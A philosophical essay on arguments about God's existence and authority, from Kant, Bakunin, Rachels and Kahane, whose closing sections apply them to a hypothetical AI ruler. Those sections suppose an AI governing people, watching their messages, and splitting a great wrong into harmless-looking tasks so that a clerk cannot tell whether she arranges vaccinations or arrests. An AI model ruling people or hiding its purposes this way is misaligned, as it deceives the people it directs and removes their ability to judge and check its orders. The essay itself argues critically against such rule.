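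In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant gives God a larger role. He thinks people corrupt one another even when each means well, so they need a community devoted to virtue. The people of a state can make its laws themselves because those laws govern outward conduct. But virtue depends on motives, which no human legislator can inspect, so this community needs a lawgiver who can. In *Kant's Religious Argument for the Existence of God*, Palmquist (2009) reads this as an argument that God exists, since Kant thinks nobody can conceive how such a community could begin without presupposing God's existence.

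Kant was glad that God isn't more obvious. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he says that people would obey the moral law more often if God and eternity stood constantly before their eyes, but mostly out of fear. Human conduct would then be like a puppet show, he says, in which the figures make all the right gestures but have no life in them.

### Bakunin's master

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wanted no ruler at all. In *God and the State*, he argues that if God exists, people are slaves, but people can and must be free, so God does not exist.

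The claim that people "must" be free gives this argument little support, because the fact that people ought to be free doesn't show that they are. The claim that they "can" be free supports it better, because if God's existence would make freedom impossible, and freedom is possible, then there is no God. But a believer who accepted that God's existence makes people slaves would conclude that freedom is impossible. Bakunin also says that God could serve human liberty only by no longer existing, but that is a reason to hope there is no God rather than evidence that there is none.

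Bakunin's argument depends mostly on the premise that God's existence makes people slaves. He supports it partly by saying that even a liberal master is still a master, which is the republican complaint about benevolent rulers. He also argues that if God is truth and justice, then human beings are falsehood and iniquity. In his view, they then can't find justice themselves and have to wait for God to reveal it, which subjects them to the Church, and then to the state that the Church blesses.

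Bakunin's argument treats goodness as a fixed stock, so that whatever God has, people lack. Aquinas thought that creatures have real goodness, which they get from God, and pupils don't become less wise when their teacher becomes wiser. Kant would reject Bakunin's next step, that people can't discover justice by themselves, since he thinks they can work out what it requires by reasoning. Bakunin's argument works best against a God whose will people could learn only from priests.

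### Can a moral agent worship anything?

In *God and Human Attitudes* (1971), the American moral philosopher James Rachels used the conflict between obedience and moral judgement to argue that God cannot exist. He later revised the argument in *God and Moral Autonomy*.

Rachels begins by explaining what people do when they worship. They accept the role of God's child, which takes priority over all their other roles. Feeling awe isn't enough, since people feel awe at an eclipse without worshipping it. Rachels compares worship to the ceremony that makes someone an English prince, in which the prince kneels, receives a crown and swears loyalty to the queen. She could break an egg into his palm instead, provided everyone understood that he was accepting the role of prince and its duties.

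Rachels then argues that "God" is a title, like "president", and not a name, like "Richard Nixon". Anyone who is president has the power to veto laws, and any being that is God has an unlimited claim to obedience. To call a being God while reserving the right to disobey it would be a contradiction. His argument then runs as follows:

- If any being is God, it must be a fitting object of worship.
- To worship a being is to accept that it has an unqualified claim to one's obedience.
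- A moral agent has to act on his or her own best judgement of what is right, and so can't accept such a claim.
- No being, therefore, could be a fitting object of worship, and there can be no God.

Some believers will reject the claim that worship involves so much obedience, which *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God* calls the total submission thesis and attributes to both Rachels and the philosopher Aikin. For example, Abraham worshipped God and still haggled over Sodom, though Rachels points out that he apologised as he did so, as if he knew it was out of place. Rachels also considers a God who commands only that people follow their consciences. Worshippers of this God would still have committed themselves to obeying any other commands God gave.

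Philip Quinn argues in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975) that Rachels's argument is unsound because a perfectly good God would command only what is right. Someone who promises to obey God in everything has therefore not promised to do anything wrong, and obedience will never conflict with a sound conscience.

Rachels answers that people can't know whether a being is perfectly good without judging whether its commands are right. If the being orders something that seems wrong by their own best judgement, they have a good reason not to call it God. Kant said much the same about the sacrifice of Isaac in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). He wrote that Abraham should have told the voice he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but unsure whether the voice was God's.

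This is a good answer to Quinn, but it weakens Rachels's argument. If believers have to judge a command before they accept that it comes from God, they haven't given up their judgement. They can sincerely promise to obey whatever God commands, because they would conclude that a voice ordering atrocities isn't God's. Moral agents still can't promise to obey a particular voice whatever it says, so Rachels has a strong case against Abraham's willingness to sacrifice Isaac, but a weaker one against worship.

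Augustine and Calvin would object that sin has corrupted people's consciences, so nobody is fit to judge God's commands. Rachels replies that people who believe this still rely on at least one moral judgement of their own, namely that whatever this being requires is right. He is correct, but one judgement is not much, since a man who decides at 20 to trust a church and never thinks about right and wrong again has also made one.

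### Kahane on staying a child for ever

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane finds Rachels's case against God's existence unpersuasive, but thinks it contains a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. In *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011), he uses "anti-theism" to mean the view that people should want God not to exist. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that.

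Kahane objects to people's position under God, without accusing God of doing anything wrong. An all-knowing God can't help knowing everyone's thoughts, but people still have no privacy. A God who created people for a purpose may be entirely kind, but those people are still part of somebody else's plan. They would also rank far below God in moral status, however well God treated them.

Kahane (2018), in *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped*, compares being subordinate to God to never growing up. He quotes a Catholic writer, Peter Kreeft, who regards it as a gift that people remain children even in heaven. Kahane also mentions a wife who follows her husband's every order and a butler who devotes his entire life to his master. People find such servility distasteful even if the husband or master is kind, and the usual explanation is that the servile person has forgotten that the two are equals.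 In a world with God, people really would be inferior and a kind of servility would be appropriate, which Kahane thinks makes the situation worse.

Kahane wants a kingdom of ends with no ruler, whereas Kant thought it could have a head without lowering the status of its members, because they also made its laws. Kahane objects mainly to God's higher rank, so his objection would remain even if God gave only commands that people would have given themselves.

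Kraay and Dragos (2013), in *On Preferring God's Non-Existence*, reply that subordination isn't always bad. Children are subordinate to their parents, and only extreme anarchists object to being subordinate to the law. Kahane answers that childhood is supposed to end, and that legitimate laws rest on the joint will of equals. Kraay and Dragos also observe that subordination doesn't follow from God's being all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good alone. A follower of Murphy could accept this, since Murphy thinks these perfections give people reasons to comply without putting them under God's authority. Kahane would still ask whether anyone seriously believes that people are God's moral equals.

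They base their most ambitious reply on a principle from debates about suffering. A perfectly good God would allow an evil only if it were necessary for a sufficiently great good or to prevent a sufficiently great evil. Any loss of independence would therefore have to be worth it, and God's existence couldn't make the world far worse overall.

Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, argues that this compares the wrong worlds. Suppose that a world with God and people is worth 10, a world with God and no people is worth 6, and a world with people and no God is worth 12. God is right to create people, since 10 is more than 6, but the world without God is still the best of the three. The figures are invented, and a theist can dispute the 12, but the principle about evil doesn't rule it out, so the two sides have to argue about how much independence is worth.

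Kahane also makes the more personal argument that some people care so much about independence and privacy that God's existence would make their lives meaningless. Kraay and Dragos doubt this. Hobbes wasted a lot of effort trying to prove that pi is a fraction, and they imagine a "Schmobbes" who did nothing else. The proof is impossible, but they see no reason why Schmobbes couldn't have had a rich and meaningful life. Penner's *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument* also rejects Kahane's argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, Penner objects that people are often wrong about what will make their lives meaningful. The encyclopedia article also gives the philosopher Kirk Lougheed's reply that few people would deny that independence and privacy can contribute to a meaningful life.

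The same article describes a related argument about dignity, that parents who have a child merely to get help on the farm or to produce a famous musician don't respect the child's right to choose her own life. Augustine could reply that God, unlike such parents, wants nothing for himself. This answers only part of the objection, because parents might plan their daughter's career as a violinist entirely for her own good, and she could still object that they hadn't asked her.

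Kahane's argument appeals most to people who already value independence highly, and he admits he can do little to persuade anyone who doesn't. But it shows that a person can believe God is perfectly good and still regret having a superior.

### A ruler that wants no worship

Kahane says that most of the benefits people hope to get from God could come from elsewhere. Even the good of a personal relationship with God, he thinks, requires only "someone who is immensely powerful, knowledgeable and nice". A friendly superintelligence would fit that description. But if it also ruled, it would bring back much of the hierarchy Kahane wants to escape. Someone who agrees with him should therefore want an AI to provide benefits such as medicines and flood forecasts, but not to rule.

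His complaint about privacy changes when the ruler is an AI. God can't avoid knowing what people think, but an AI could leave the microphones off, so people could reasonably insist that it do so. The complaint about rank changes more. If greater intelligence doesn't make an AI a higher being, then people who treat it as one are making the butler's mistake. On this point, self-respect gives people a stronger reason to resist an AI than to resist God.

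Rachels's objection applies to any ruler that demands unqualified obedience, so it would apply to an AI even if nobody worshipped it. Quinn's reply can't be used to defend an AI ruler, because perfect goodness is part of the meaning of "God" but not of "AI". Believers can conclude that a voice ordering a massacre isn't God's, but citizens can't use the same reasoning to deny that such an order came from their AI ruler. If they had promised to obey it in everything, they would have made exactly the promise that moral agents can't make.

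An AI ruler might require only outward compliance, leaving people free to criticise it and to refuse orders they thought clearly immoral. Someone who considers a tax unfair can pay it and complain without giving up his own moral judgment. Kant allowed for this kind of obedience, but he thought that the people should make the laws about outward conduct and that only laws about motives required a superhuman lawgiver.

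An AI that studied everybody's messages might learn much about their motives, but it would be a poor substitute for Kant's God. People would know it was watching them, so they might behave well out of fear, as in Kant's image of the puppet show. It also couldn't be the head of the kingdom of ends, who must have no needs and unlimited power, because it needs electricity and its power has limits. If it were a moral agent, it would be another member of the kingdom, with the same duties as everyone else.

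### Obeying what nobody can check

Bakunin has no objection to expertise. He defers to the bootmaker about boots, but he wants to consult several experts and keep his right to criticise them. He then imagines an academy of the best scientists, inspired only by love of truth, that makes laws for everyone. He calls this a monstrosity, partly because science is always incomplete and power would corrupt the scientists. He adds that people who understood why the academy's laws were right wouldn't need the academy, and that people who obeyed without understanding, out of reverence for science, would be a society of brutes.

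His choice between understanding and reverence omits a third option, which is to rely on a superior because of its track record. Suppose an AI tells the engineer in charge of a dam to open the gates. If she can follow its calculations and agrees with them, she is acting on her own judgement and the AI is in effect her adviser. If she can't follow them, she may still know that its forecasts have been better than hers for ten winters, and she can decide for her own reasons to rely on it. She then keeps her autonomy, but only indirectly, because she has judged the AI's reliability rather than the case for opening the gates.

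But a good forecasting record doesn't show that the ruler can judge which village should flood. If she can't assess the ruler's reasons on that question either, her trust is closer to a believer's trust in God, but without the believer's assurance that the ruler is perfectly good.

Rachels allows people to follow advice blindly on occasion, when ignorance, inexperience or lack of time prevents them from forming a reasonable judgement, but he forbids them to make this a general strategy of living. Citizens ruled by an AI much wiser than they are would be comparatively ignorant about nearly every public question. They could appeal to Rachels's exception each time they deferred to the AI, and together these occasions would amount to the way of life he rules out.

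Kant's essay *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) describes how comfortable such a life can be. People have a book to understand things for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet, so they don't need to make any effort. Kant thinks most of them could learn to walk alone after a few falls, but their guardians keep warning them how dangerous it is. The first citizens to choose an AI ruler might have excellent reasons for trusting it, but their grandchildren, who had never made a public decision, might be unable to tell whether those reasons still held.

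People could at least refuse orders that were plainly wrong. Abraham didn't need to understand God's plans to know that he shouldn't kill his son, and nobody needs to understand an AI's reasoning to refuse to shoot a prisoner. But an AI could divide a great wrong into many harmless-looking tasks. If it tells a clerk to move 300 names from one list to another, she can't tell whether she is arranging vaccinations or arrests, so she sees nothing to object to. To obey responsibly, she would need to know what the lists were for and be able to confirm it with someone other than the AI.
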